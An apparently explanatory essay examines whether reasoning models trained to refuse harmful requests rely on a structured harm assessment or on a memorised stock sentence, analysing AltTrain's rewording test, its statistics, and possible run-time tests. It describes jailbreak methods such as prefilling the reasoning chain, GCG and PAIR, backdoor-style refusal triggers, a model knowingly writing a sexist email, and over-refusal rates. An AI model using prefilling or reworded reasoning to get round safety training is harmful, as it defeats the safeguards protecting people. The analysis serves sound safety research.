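# Whether reasoning-based refusal survives rewording of the reasoning chain

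## How models are trained to reason before refusing

A large reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it gives its final answer. Developers built these models mainly for mathematics and programming, and safety researchers soon found that many of them would reason just as carefully about how to help with a crime. A common remedy is further training on examples in which the reasoning includes a short safety assessment, followed by a refusal if the request is harmful. The wording of that assessment is often fixed. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sentence to end the reasoning about every harmful training request: "Therefore, no further consideration is necessary for this instruction." Models trained with this method, called AltTrain, refuse most harmful requests. They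 may have learned to check whether a request is harmful, or they may have learned only to produce that sentence and refuse after it. Rewording the sentence is one way to distinguish these explanations, though how much the test can settle depends heavily on how the researcher runs it.

### Chains and answers

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in the request and everything written so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the step. An ordinary chat model starts its reply with the first token after the request. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that the choice between "Sorry, I can't" and "Sure, I can" therefore falls at the boundary between request and reply. A reasoning model first writes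 its reasoning chain between two special markers, and then writes the answer. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) write the whole response as y = y_CoT ⊕ y_ans, where y_CoT is the chain, y_ans is the answer and ⊕ joins them end to end. The model generates both parts by the same process, so the chain is part of its input when it writes the answer.

Each sentence of the chain therefore shifts the odds of what comes after it, sometimes by a lot. Yamaguchi and colleagues took a request for instructions on identity theft, wrote the first sentence of the chain themselves (a technique called prefilling) and let the model continue 15 times. When the chain opened with "Okay, so someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the average compliance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.00. When it opened with "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft",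 the score was 0.98, although the two openings mean nearly the same thing. The researchers had picked prompts whose outcome varied from chain to chain, so the example shows how strong the effect can be but not how common it is.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

Most of the methods below use supervised fine-tuning, further training in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. The training procedure goes through each example response token by token and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce

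L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the request and p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next in the example. This objective scores exact tokens. A paraphrase with the same meaning earns no credit. So when a model meets the same sentence at the end of some 900 training chains, the objective pushes it directly towards producing that sentence. Whatever the model learns about harmfulness, it learns because that helps to predict when the sentence is due.

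In distillation, the example responses come from another, usually stronger, model called the teacher. The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1, its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. Many experiments on safety reasoning use these distilled models, which have short names such as R1-7B and R1-8B that give their size in billions of parameters. R1 itself was trained partly with a safety reward, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found no such training documented for the smaller models. Distillation also does not reliably transfer safety from teacher to student. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, fine-tuned six student models on safety reasoning from a range of teachers and found that more capable teachers did not always produce safer students. The students learned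 the manner of reasoning but still gave unsafe answers, which were closer than their safe answers to what they would have written before training.

### Why reasoning models needed new safety training

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, compared the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B with the version that DeepSeek distilled from R1. On 313 harmful requests, the chat version responded safely 99.0% of the time and the distilled version 59.1%. Part of that gap is expected, because DeepSeek started from the base model, which had no safety training. But Jiang and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek built from a thoroughly safety-trained chat model was still less safe than that chat model.

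Reasoning models seem to comply with harmful requests even when they can recognise the harm. In and colleagues asked seven reasoning models to label requests as benign or harmful. The models did so almost perfectly, but then complied with the harmful ones. In one transcript, the researchers had started the model's reasoning with a promise not to respond if the instruction was harmful. The model wrote that a sexist email about a colleague would be "unethical and illegal", noted that the user had requested one, and produced it. In and colleagues blame the reasoning structure, meaning the order and function of the steps in a chain. Training on mathematics and code teaches models to understand the problem and then solve it, with no step at which they might stop. The transcript fits this explanation well. The labelling test is weaker support than it looks, because the researchers asked the models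 directly whether requests were harmful, and a model that can answer correctly may not check for harm without being asked.

### Four kinds of safety training

One approach starts from a written policy. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the version used for the company's o-series models, beginning with o1. OpenAI first trained a reasoning model for helpfulness, with no safety data. It then put the relevant part of its safety policy in the model's instructions, collected reasoning chains that referred to the policy, and deleted the policy from the instructions. Fine-tuning on the resulting examples taught the model to recall the policy without being shown it. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, with a second model that had access to the policy scoring the responses. Wang and colleagues built a small public counterpart, STAR-1. They wrote policies for eight categories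 of harm, had R1 reason about some 41,000 harmful instructions, each shown with the matching policy, kept only the 2,368 responses that got full marks from GPT-4o on three criteria, and selected 1,000 of those. Fine-tuning on this set raised R1-7B's average share of safe responses from 45.4% to 93.3%. The reasoning chains in such data are specific to each request, so their wording varies.

SafeChain filters the reasoning chains that a model writes naturally. Jiang and colleagues had a distilled R1 model answer 50,000 prompts five times each, and kept a prompt only if Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judged all five responses safe. That left 40,000 prompts, each paired with one of its responses chosen at random. Training on this data improved safety modestly, raising R1-7B's share of safe responses from 36.4% to 53.4% on one test set. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should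 We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, got a similar result with filtered chains from the full R1, which reduced their 7-billion-parameter model's compliance with harmful requests from 63.3% to 38.0%. In and colleagues argue that natural chains, however well filtered, still train the model on the old understand-then-solve structure.

Other researchers write the safety step to a fixed pattern, called a safety template. AltTrain and SafePath both use one, and SafePath trains a model to begin its reasoning with a short set phrase about safety. A template can also fix the procedure and leave the wording freer. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write chains that check each request against eight predefined categories of harm, and training on those chains brought the same 7-billion-parameter model down to 4.0%. Whether refusal survives rewording matters most for templates, because their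 training data are repetitive by design.

The simplest option is to train on refusals with no reasoning. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, used a dataset called DirectRefusal, in which a bare statement such as "I should not answer this question" replaces the chain. It restored safety better than SafeChain did, but lowered a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's reasoning accuracy by about 15 points. In and colleagues trained on the same refusals and measured a loss of only 0.3 points at that size. On R1-7B, they found that harmfulness dropped from 82.2% to 6.8%, but the score on a coding test fell from 77.4% to 31.1%. Zhang and colleagues trained on an empty chain followed by a stock apology. Compliance stayed at 63.3% on their distilled 7-billion-parameter model but fell from 60.0% to 1.3% on Qwen3-14B, a newer model. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents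 Alongside Statutes*, trained a small reasoning model on a one-line apology. It refused all plain harmful requests, but gave in to about half of them under an automated attack and became markedly less helpful on harmless ones. The results are uneven, but they show that a model can reach a low harmfulness rate without meaningful reasoning.

### Measuring refusal

The harmfulness rate is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Lower is better for both. If a model complies with 10 of 200 harmful requests and refuses 50 of 250 harmless ones, its harmfulness rate is 5% and its over-refusal rate is 20%. A program that refused every request would have a harmfulness rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%.

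Training can produce a model that refuses most requests, even harmless ones. When In and colleagues trained R1-7B without any harmless examples, it had a harmfulness rate of 2.3% and an over-refusal rate of 84.4%. With 500 harmless examples, the harmfulness rate was 73.4% and the over-refusal rate was 2%. Both rates are therefore needed to support a claim that a change to the reasoning left safety intact.

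Terminology varies a little. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, speak of a harmfulness rate for plain requests and an attack success rate when someone is trying to get around the model's safety training, an attempt known as a jailbreak. Other researchers report the share of safe responses, which is the same measurement subtracted from 100%. Four test sets recur:

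- StrongREJECT contains about 310 requests that violate AI companies' usage policies. The name also covers an automatic grader that scores how specifically and convincingly a response complies.
- JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests, which researchers use plain or wrapped in an attack.
- WildJailbreak contains jailbreak prompts that language models wrote using tactics from real users' conversations. Researchers often test on a sample of 250.
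- XSTest supplies 250 harmless requests with alarming surfaces, such as a question about how to eliminate jobs at one's company, and measures over-refusal.

Results from different papers can be hard to compare even when they use the same test set. Wang and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter STAR-1 model gave unsafe responses to 12.4% of WildJailbreak prompts, but In and colleagues got 52.4% when they tested the published model on 250 prompts from the same collection. Wang and colleagues used Llama Guard as the judge, whereas In and colleagues took a vote among three language models and capped responses at 1,024 tokens. The sample of prompts may also have differed. The rate for the untrained R1-7B was also higher in the second paper, at 91.6% compared with 50.0%, so the measuring procedure probably accounts for most of the discrepancy. Automatic judges also vary in accuracy.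 When Jiang and colleagues checked four of them against human labels on 272 responses, simple matching of refusal phrases agreed with the humans 70.2% of the time and Llama Guard 88.2%. Exact figures are therefore comparable within a paper, but comparisons across papers are useful mainly for the direction of an effect.

### Why wording is under suspicion

This suspicion goes back to work on chat models. Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained versions of Llama-2 and Gemma with their base models, token by token, and found that they differ mostly in the first few tokens of a reply, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. They also forced the base Llama-2-7B to begin its replies with a stock refusal. The model complied with 68.6% of harmful requests without the added opening, 16.4% when its reply began with "I cannot", and 2.1% when it began with "I apologize, but I cannot". It continued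 the refusals without any safety training because text that begins this way seldom goes on to offer help.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why safety training mainly changes the opening of a response. Language models tend to continue consistently with what they have already written. If the base model already gives the next word of a refusal a probability of 0.99, that word adds only 0.01 to the training loss, whereas an opening word with a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0. Nearly all the adjustment then goes into the opening. In two Llama models, the measured probabilities rose steeply after the first few tokens but levelled off around 0.5, so the real effect is weaker than this example suggests. A stock sentence in a reasoning chain could work in the same way. Training would only have to make the sentence appear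 after a harmful request, and the model would then tend to continue with a refusal. Both studies used models that answer without a reasoning chain, so this remains a conjecture for reasoning models.

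## Retraining with a reworded template

AltTrain is well suited to testing this conjecture because its training data repeat a single sentence so often. Its developers, In and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST, changed that sentence in the training data, trained new models on the result and found that they still refused at almost the same rate. But the test was small, and the rate of refusing harmless requests changed more than the developers' summary suggests.

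### From the diagnosis to three steps

In and colleagues built the method on their diagnosis that reasoning models can detect harm but have learned to solve whatever the user asks. Their evidence that models detect harm is the labelling test, whose form the method borrows. The researchers took 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests and started the model's reasoning chain for it, ending with the words "I think this query is". They compared the probabilities the model gave "harmful" and "benign" as the next word. Their score was the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher probability of "harmful" than a randomly chosen harmless one. The score depends only on how the requests rank, so a model could favour "harmful" for every request and still score perfectly.

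Because a model that can detect harm may not check for it unasked, the natural remedy is to put an explicit check in every chain. Prompting the model to assess the request first left a substantial rate of harmful responses, so In and colleagues trained models to write the assessment themselves. Their reasoning structure has three steps:

1. Problem understanding: the model restates what the user wants.
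2. Harmfulness assessment: it states whether the request is harmful, and why.
3. Conditional reasoning: if the assessment was "harmful", it stops at once, and otherwise it works on the request as usual.

The first step, understanding the problem, does not directly improve safety. In and colleagues kept it because reasoning models usually start this way, and they worried that an unfamiliar opening would disrupt the reasoning that follows. To check how common this opening is, they had GPT-4.1 find the problem-understanding part in 1,000 of R1's chains. It picked the first section in 985 of them.

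### Building a training example

In and colleagues illustrate the format with a request for a blog post arguing that the world would be better if everyone over fifty were killed. For the first step, they keep only the opening sentence of an R1 chain about the request, which begins "Okay, so I need to write a blog post". For the second, they ask GPT-4o whether the request has harmful intent and have it explain why in one sentence, starting with "I think this instruction is". The assessment in the illustration is that the instruction is "extremely harmful" because it promotes genocide. For the third step, they add the stock sentence "Therefore, no further consideration is necessary for this instruction" and the marker that closes the reasoning. The example ends there, without a final answer or even an apology.

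A harmless example starts the same way but is much longer. Suppose the request is the XSTest question about where to buy something to weed a garden with. R1-7B's chain opens with "Okay, so I need to figure out where to buy something", and that opening sentence becomes the first step. GPT-4o's sentence comes next and begins "I think this instruction is not harmful because". The rest of the original chain follows, then the closing marker and a full answer.

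The harmless branch may also have a stock sentence. In three published transcripts, the trained model judges a request harmless and then writes "Therefore, let's address your request". The description of the training data mentions no such sentence, but the model is unlikely to have produced the same wording three times by chance.

The two branches differ greatly in length. An average training example has 167 tokens: 24 for problem understanding, 29 for the assessment and 114 for conditional reasoning. The stock sentence has only about a dozen tokens, so a harmful example has roughly 65 in total. For conditional reasoning to average 114 tokens, that step must take about 1,000 in a harmless example.

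The model therefore learns partly when to stop from the harmful examples. It practises writing an assessment and, if the verdict is "harmful", a short sentence and the closing marker, but never a refusal. In and colleagues left out the answers to save tokens and found no loss of safety or reasoning ability. In their efficiency comparison, the trained models wrote only 69 tokens per query, about the length of a harmful training example. Some transcripts end with "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request", which the model must have learned before this training. The apology makes little difference to the harmfulness rate, because a model that stops after the short sentence hasn't complied with the request.

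### Training and main results

The training set is small. In and colleagues drew about 900 harmful and 100 harmless requests at random from the SafeChain data and did not select them for quality. They trained with low-rank adapters, which leave the model's original weights frozen. For a weight matrix W, the training procedure learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then uses

W′ = W + (α/r)BA,

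where r is the width of the thin matrices and α sets the size of the correction. In and colleagues set both to 16. At that setting, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights and its adapter about 131,000. Training ran for 15 epochs, or passes through the data, and took about an hour on one graphics card for the 8-billion-parameter model. Over those 15 passes, the model trained on the stock sentence some 13,500 times.

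In and colleagues measured harmfulness on six sets of prompts. Three were StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench and WildJailbreak. The other three applied known attacks to JailbreakBench requests: GCG, which appends a string of characters found by automated search; PAIR, which has a second language model repeatedly rewrite the request; and a collection of hand-written jailbreaks. Average harmfulness, with each set weighted equally, fell from 82.2% to 14.3% on R1-7B and from 83.5% to 4.8% on R1-8B.

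Compliance varied considerably between prompt sets. The trained 7B model still complied with 36.8% of the WildJailbreak prompts and 23.4% of the PAIR prompts, but with no more than 10% of any other set. The trained 8B model complied with 21.2% of the WildJailbreak prompts and no more than 5% of any other set. The 1.5B, 14B and 32B versions of R1 averaged between 3.7% and 6.4% after training. In and colleagues also tried an attack that starts with an innocent question and escalates over several turns. It succeeded in 6 of 40 conversations with AltTrain models and in 21 of 40 with the untrained ones.

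The gain in safety came with more over-refusal, which rose from 0% to 31.6% on the 7B model and from 0.4% to 14.0% on the 8B model. The average reasoning score, taken over three mathematics tests and a coding test, fell from 72.6 to 69.5 on the 7B model and rose from 58.1 to 59.8 on the 8B model. Over-refusal depended heavily on the amount of training data. On the 7B model, it was 71.6% with 500 examples and 2.4% with 3,000, while harmfulness stayed between 7.2% and 14.3%.

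### The rewording test

For the rewording test, In and colleagues replaced the stock sentence with "Hence, this instruction requires no additional consideration" and trained R1-7B and R1-8B again. The new sentence has the same meaning and nearly the same length as the old one, and it also comes directly before the closing marker. It even keeps the words "this instruction" and "consideration". The results were as follows, with all figures in percent:

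| | Harmfulness, 7B | Harmfulness, 8B | Over-refusal, 7B | Over-refusal, 8B | Reasoning, 7B | Reasoning, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 82.2 | 83.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 72.6 | 58.1 |
| Original sentence | 14.3 | 4.8 | 31.6 | 14.0 | 69.5 | 59.8 |
| Reworded sentence | 12.5 | 5.6 | 20.4 | 10.4 | 68.3 | 59.9 |

In and colleagues write that performance "remains consistent across phrasings" and conclude that "the model follows our reasoning structure rather than depending on a particular template". Elsewhere they make the stronger claim that the template can be replaced with "any sentence conveying the same intent". They tested only one close paraphrase, which is weak support for a claim that broad.

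The reworded sentence reduced harmfulness about as much as the original. The original lowered the 7B model's rate by 67.9 points and the reworded one by 69.7. On the 8B model, the reductions were 78.7 and 77.9 points. Reasoning scores also barely changed, and the largest difference was a 1.2-point drop on the 7B model. One of the four reasoning tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so one more wrong answer on it lowers the average by 0.8 points.

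Over-refusal was less consistent between the two wordings. Of the 250 XSTest prompts, the 7B model refused 79 when trained on the original sentence and 51 when trained on the reworded one. For the 8B model, the counts were 35 and 26. Both changes are improvements, so they don't contradict the claim that safety survives the rewording, but the wording may have had an effect of its own.

### How much of the difference could be chance

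Some difference between two models would appear even if they were equally prone to refuse, because each rate comes from a limited number of prompts. A rate p measured on n prompts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the difference between two models, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the formula

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²).

On the 7B model, over-refusal differs by 11.2 points between the two wordings. The standard errors for the two wordings are 2.9 and 2.5 points, which combine to 3.9, so the difference is about 2.9 standard errors. Chance in the choice of prompts would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about four times in a thousand. The table allows six such comparisons, which makes it slightly more likely that one of them would show a gap like this by chance, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. The 8B model's difference of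 3.6 points is only 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance.

This calculation treats the two samples as independent, but both models answered the same 250 prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing such models prompt by prompt, because models tend to agree about which items are hard, which reduces the uncertainty in the difference. Suppose the original 7B model refused 38 prompts that the one retrained with the reworded template answered, and the reverse happened on 10. The difference would still be 28 prompts, but it would be 4.2 standard errors. In and colleagues give only the totals, so the true figure is unknown, but it is probably above 2.9.

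By the same arithmetic, the changes in harmfulness are well within chance. From the published rates on the six sets, the average for the original sentence has a standard error of about 1.3 points on the 7B model and 0.7 on the 8B model. If the reworded models are about as noisy, the differences between wordings have standard errors of roughly 1.8 and 0.9. The observed differences are 1.8 and 0.8. Several of the sets reuse JailbreakBench requests, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. Even so, the test would have detected the loss of a substantial part of a gain of 68 or 79 points. "Consistent" is therefore a fair description of the harmfulness results, though not of over-refusal on at least the 7B model.

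### The missing repeat runs

These standard errors don't account for randomness in training. Fine-tuning starts with some of the adapter weights set at random and normally shuffles the examples, so a different random seed gives a somewhat different model from the same data. In and colleagues trained one model of each size on each wording. They don't report how much the over-refusal rate changes when a model is retrained on the original sentence with a different seed, and without that figure we can't attribute the drop to the wording.

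Experiments with different models and data give a rough idea of how much results vary between training runs. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three recipes for training Qwen3-8B to refuse selectively. At matching points in training, the largest difference between seeds was 8.0 points for over-refusal on XSTest, the least stable measure, and 2.3 points for unsafe responses to harmful requests. The 3.6-point change on AltTrain's 8B model and both changes in harmfulness are unremarkable by this standard. The 11.2-point change on the 7B model is larger than any of these seed differences, but not by enough to rule out retraining noise.

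Two other papers suggest the same. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examines groups of five models fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings but different seeds. Their harmfulness scores varied even at a temperature of zero, where the seed was the only source of variation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found what its title states, so the original and reworded AltTrain models may fail on different requests despite their similar totals.

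The repeated runs that In and colleagues report measure how much one model's results vary with sampling, not how much they vary with training. The main results use greedy decoding (a temperature of zero), in which the software always picks the most probable next token. As a check, they set the temperature to 1.0, so that the software picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and tested each finished model five times. The 7B model's average harmfulness was 16.7%, with a printed deviation of 1.6, and its over-refusal rate was 27.2%, with a deviation of 1.3. A second training run could differ by far more than these deviations. In and colleagues also ran this check only on models trained with the original sentence, not on those trained with reworded ones.

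The deviation printed beside each average appears to be the mean of the deviations for the six prompt sets. On the 8B model those are 0.4, 0.4, 2.1, 2.0, 1.5 and 5.4, which average 1.97, and the table gives 2.0. But an average of six results varies less than the results themselves, because ups and downs partly cancel. If the sets vary independently, the deviation of the average is the square root of the sum of the squared deviations, divided by six, or about 1.1. The printed figure therefore overstates the sampling noise in the average by nearly a factor of two.

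In the repeated runs, changing only the temperature moved the 8B model's harmfulness from 4.8% to 7.7% and the 7B model's over-refusal from 31.6% to 27.2%. The shift in harmfulness is larger than either one that came with the rewording. Greedy decoding (temperature zero) is not perfectly repeatable either. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), models flipped between refusing and complying with the same prompt at an average rate of 19.4% at a temperature of 1.0 and 7.8% at zero.

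### Changing who wrote the assessments

In and colleagues also varied the assessment that comes before the stock sentence in the safety reasoning, by having models other than GPT-4o write it. The 7B model's harmfulness was 12.1% with assessments from Llama-3.1-70B and 13.1% with those from Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 14.3% for GPT-4o. Over-refusal was 23.6% with Llama and 30.4% with Qwen, compared with 31.6% for GPT-4o. They conclude that the method does not rely on a particularly powerful model to write the assessments.

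The choice of which model's assessments to train on mattered more for the 8B model. Harmfulness was 4.8% with GPT-4o's assessments but about double that with Llama's (9.4%) and Qwen's (9.6%), a larger difference than the choice of prompts would readily explain. Most of the safety gain remained, since even 9.6% is 74 points below the untrained model. Over-refusal fell from 14.0% with GPT-4o's assessments to 10.8% with Llama's and 6.4% with Qwen's, so the 8B models trained on Llama's and Qwen's assessments refused both harmful and harmless requests less often.

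This test is broader in one respect than rewording the stock sentence, because it changes a different sentence in every training example. But Llama and Qwen may also have given different reasons from GPT-4o's or labeled different requests as harmful, and the results can't separate these effects from a change of phrasing.

Replacing the stock sentence changed the models' safety results about as much as changing the writer of the assessments did. The 7B model's over-refusal ranged from 23.6% to 31.6% across the three assessment writers, and it was 20.4% with the reworded sentence, just below that range. The other three safety figures for the models trained on the reworded sentence all fall within the corresponding ranges.

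In and colleagues never reworded the opening phrase, "I think this instruction is". They describe a single assessment prompt, which requires the answer to begin this way, so Llama and Qwen presumably began as GPT-4o did. In the harmful examples, "harmful because" usually follows the phrase. The model trained on this phrase even more often than on the stock sentence, since it also appears in the harmless examples, and the choice between stopping and continuing depends on the words right after it. A model that had memorised the phrase, and refused whenever "harmful" followed it, could have passed both of their tests.

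### An earlier version of the method

The same group had published a nearly identical method eight months earlier, in August 2025. *R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) attributed unsafe reasoning to a failure to activate knowledge the model already has, and proposed an explicit assessment to trigger it. The group used the same three steps, though they called the last one solution reasoning, and gave GPT-4o the same assessment prompt. They also trained on 900 harmful and 100 harmless examples for 15 epochs and left out the answers to harmful requests.

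The *R1-ACT* paper does not test different wordings of the template. Its one component study starts from the untrained model and adds refusal training, then the reasoning structure, then the harmless examples, but never rewords the stock sentence.

The paper prints the stock sentence as "Therefore, there is no further consideration is necessary for this instruction". A transcript in *R1-ACT* contains the grammatical form, which suggests that the garbled version is a slip in the text. The R1-ACT and AltTrain models are very likely the same models, so comparing them would not test whether training on the garbled sentence instead of the corrected one makes a difference. They have identical scores on all four reasoning tests at all four sizes that the papers share, 16 figures in total, and separate training runs would almost certainly have differed somewhere.

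The safety figures differ between the papers, probably because the grading changed. In and colleagues used a single Llama model to judge compliance in 2025 and a vote among three models in 2026. The 7B model's harmfulness on WildJailbreak is 31.6% in the earlier paper and 36.8% in the later one. If these are the same model's responses, the change of judge changed the result by 5.2 points, almost three times as much as the rewording changed the 7B model's average.

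## What a rewording test can and cannot show

In and colleagues changed the stock sentence in the training data and then trained again, so the model changed too. A researcher could instead keep the trained model and change the sentence in its reasoning while it answers. A model that has only memorised a phrase would pass the retraining test but fail this one.

### Changing the training data or changing the chain

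Call the original sentence a and the reworded one b. M_a is the model trained on examples that contain a, and M_b is the model trained on the same examples with b in its place. S(M, s) is the share of harmful requests that model M does not comply with when its reasoning contains sentence s. The retraining test measures

Δ_retrain = S(M_b, b) − S(M_a, a),

and the run-time test measures

Δ_run = S(M_a, b) − S(M_a, a).

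Each Δ is a change in safety. Zero means the rewording made no difference, and a negative number means safety fell. For the run-time test, the researcher lets M_a reason until it writes a, swaps in b, and lets the model continue. If the model never writes a, the response counts as it stands. The same formulas work for over-refusal, with the share of harmless requests refused in place of S.

The retraining test tells a developer whether the training method works with another sentence. The run-time test shows whether one trained model depends on the sentence it learned. A little algebra connects them:

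Δ_retrain = Δ_run + [S(M_b, b) − S(M_a, b)].

The bracketed term is how much training on b helps when b is the sentence in the chain. A retraining result near zero can therefore mean that the wording never mattered, or that the new wording would have made the old model unsafe and the new training restored its safety.

In the run-time test, if the researcher swaps the sentence and lets the model continue from before the marker that closes the reasoning, the result shows whether the model still stops reasoning. If the researcher also writes the marker, the model must go straight to its answer, and the result shows only whether that answer is safe. Both versions leave the assessment in the chain, so a model that passes might still depend on the fixed words "harmful because".

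### What the model might have learned

There are at least four things that training on a stock sentence could teach:

- An exact phrase: these particular words trigger refusal, and other words would not, even after training. This is less odd than it sounds, since Qi and colleagues' stock refusals worked even on a model with no safety training.
- Any consistent marker: the model refuses after whatever string recurred in its training data, regardless of what the string says.
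- The meaning of the sentence: the model refuses because the sentence says that the request deserves no further thought.
- The ordered steps: the model restates the request, judges it and acts on the judgement, and the words at each step are incidental.

The hypotheses make different predictions for five experiments. In the table, "holds" means that safety stays close to the original trained model's.

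| If the model learned | Retrain with a paraphrase | Retrain with a meaningless marker | Paraphrase at run time | Reverse the meaning at run time | Retrain without the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| an exact phrase | falls | falls | falls | falls | holds |
| any consistent marker | holds | holds | falls | falls | holds |
| the sentence's meaning | holds | falls | holds | falls | holds |
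| the ordered steps | holds | holds | holds | falls | falls |

Some of these entries are less certain than others. A meaningless marker such as "blue lantern seven" would still come after an assessment and before the end of the reasoning, so a model that had learned the ordered steps could learn to treat it as the signal to stop. Reversing the stock sentence gives "Therefore, further consideration is necessary for this instruction". That should mislead a model that follows the steps, but such a model may still refuse if it relies mainly on the assessment. Without the assessment, a model that depends only on the final sentence still has to determine when to write it, and may do so less accurately. A small loss of safety in the last column would therefore be consistent with every row.

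Failures at run time are also harder to interpret than passes. The model would not have written the swapped-in sentence at that point, so the disruption alone could change its behaviour. A researcher can check this by leaving the original sentence in place and inserting an irrelevant one beside it. If safety also falls in that case, the drop after rewording is weak evidence that the wording mattered.

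In et al. ran the experiment in the first column, where only the exact-phrase row predicts a fall in safety. Their result counts against that row but does not rule out the other three. Real models may combine several of these mechanisms, in which case safety would fall partly.

### A model that passes by memorising

Suppose M_a refuses if its reasoning contains sentence a, word for word, and complies otherwise. It writes a for 95 of 100 harmful requests, so S(M_a, a) is 95%. A developer then replaces a with b in the training data and retrains. The new model, M_b, memorises b, writes it for 95 of the 100 requests and refuses those. S(M_b, b) is also 95%, so Δ_retrain is zero, and the developer concludes that the wording does not matter.

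But if someone replaces a with b in the first model's reasoning, the phrase it relies on is gone and it complies with all 100 requests. Δ_run is −95 points, and the benefit of retraining, the bracket in the equation above, is +95. A model that understood the sentence would also have scored 95% before and after retraining, so passing the retraining test shows that the original words have no special power, but it does not rule out memorisation.

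Language models learn links like this easily. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models to give refusal-style answers to harmful requests only when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) contained a certain tag. The models gave such answers every time with the tag and 0 to 2% of the time without it. On two of the models, 10 to 20 examples with the tag were enough, and the length of the tag made little difference. AltTrain repeats its sentence in about 900 examples, which should be ample.

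The tag named a safety mode, so it had some meaning. But Li and colleagues used the same method to make the models state a fixed identity or adopt a set style, which suggests that the link doesn't require a safety-related tag. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (2024) had already proposed tying safe responses to a secret phrase that the service provider adds to every conversation, and warned against meaningful phrases because users might guess them.

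In the backdoor experiments, the operator supplies the phrase. An AltTrain model has to write its own, which requires somehow distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The backdoor results make it plausible that a memorised sentence could trigger the refusal, but they don't explain what makes the model write that sentence.

Work on mathematics shows how misleading a good score after retraining can be. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems whose reasoning a program can check step by step. None of the chains from a model trained on lightly shuffled tokens passed the check, but the model still solved 99.9% of problems of familiar difficulty, compared with 100% for a model trained on clean chains. On the hardest problems, it scored 60.1% and the clean model scored 58.0%.

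Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on chains taken from unrelated problems. It still solved 82% of the familiar problems, mostly the short ones, but its score on the hardest fell to 17.4%, barely above the 15% a program would get by always answering zero. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), however, reports that models trained on irrelevant chains did better on unfamiliar problems than models trained on correct ones. The two papers used different tasks, and neither tested refusal. Both found that a model can learn to answer well from irrelevant reasoning, at least on familiar problems.

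It would help to compare the two wordings of a safety template on requests unlike the training data, separately from other requests. For the models trained on the reworded sentence, In and colleagues give only an average over six prompt sets. If the rewording made the models do worse on the WildJailbreak prompts and better on plain requests, the average could hide the difference.

### In defence of the structural reading

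Someone who thinks the structure of the reasoning produces the behaviour can reasonably reply that if developers train with ten different sentences and get much the same behaviour each time, the models have in common the order of the steps, not the words. It is simpler to credit the structure than to suppose that ten phrases all happened to work. On this view, the toy model is logically possible, but nobody should take it very seriously.

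All ten models share a training procedure, so if fine-tuning can attach refusal to any repeated string, all ten should pass through memorisation alone. Ten successes are then as likely under the marker hypothesis as under the structural one, so they don't favour either. A single training set with a different closing sentence in every example would be more informative, because the model would have no single sentence to memorise. If that model refused as reliably as the others, the marker hypothesis could hold only if refusal were attached to some other constant feature, such as the position of the closing marker or the opening words of the assessment.

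The structural reading also allows for some memorisation. A model might properly assess each request and then end its reasoning with a memorised sentence. That sentence could be essential to the procedure, but this wouldn't show that the model had skipped the assessment.

The difference may not matter to a developer choosing a training method to make a model refuse harmful requests. The developer needs to know that the method works and does not depend on finding one particular wording. The retraining test is the right one for that purpose, because in ordinary use nobody edits the model's reasoning, and the trained model writes the sentence it was taught and refuses.

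Whether refusal depends on the exact wording matters more when the sentence might not appear as taught. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can write part of its reasoning for it. A model might also reword the sentence, for instance by reasoning in another language. And someone who reads the reasoning to check whether a model has weighed the harm needs the words to reflect an actual judgement. In these cases, a successful retraining test offers little reassurance.

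### How many wordings are enough

Even as a test of the training method, a single paraphrase is weak evidence. If a share q of all sentences with the same intent would fail, the chance that n paraphrases drawn at random from those sentences all pass is (1 − q)ⁿ. After one pass, a q as high as 95% is still consistent with the result at the usual 5% level. Ten passes lower that limit to 26%, and it takes 59 to bring it below 5%. The one close paraphrase that In and colleagues tested represents the full range of wordings even less well than a random draw would.

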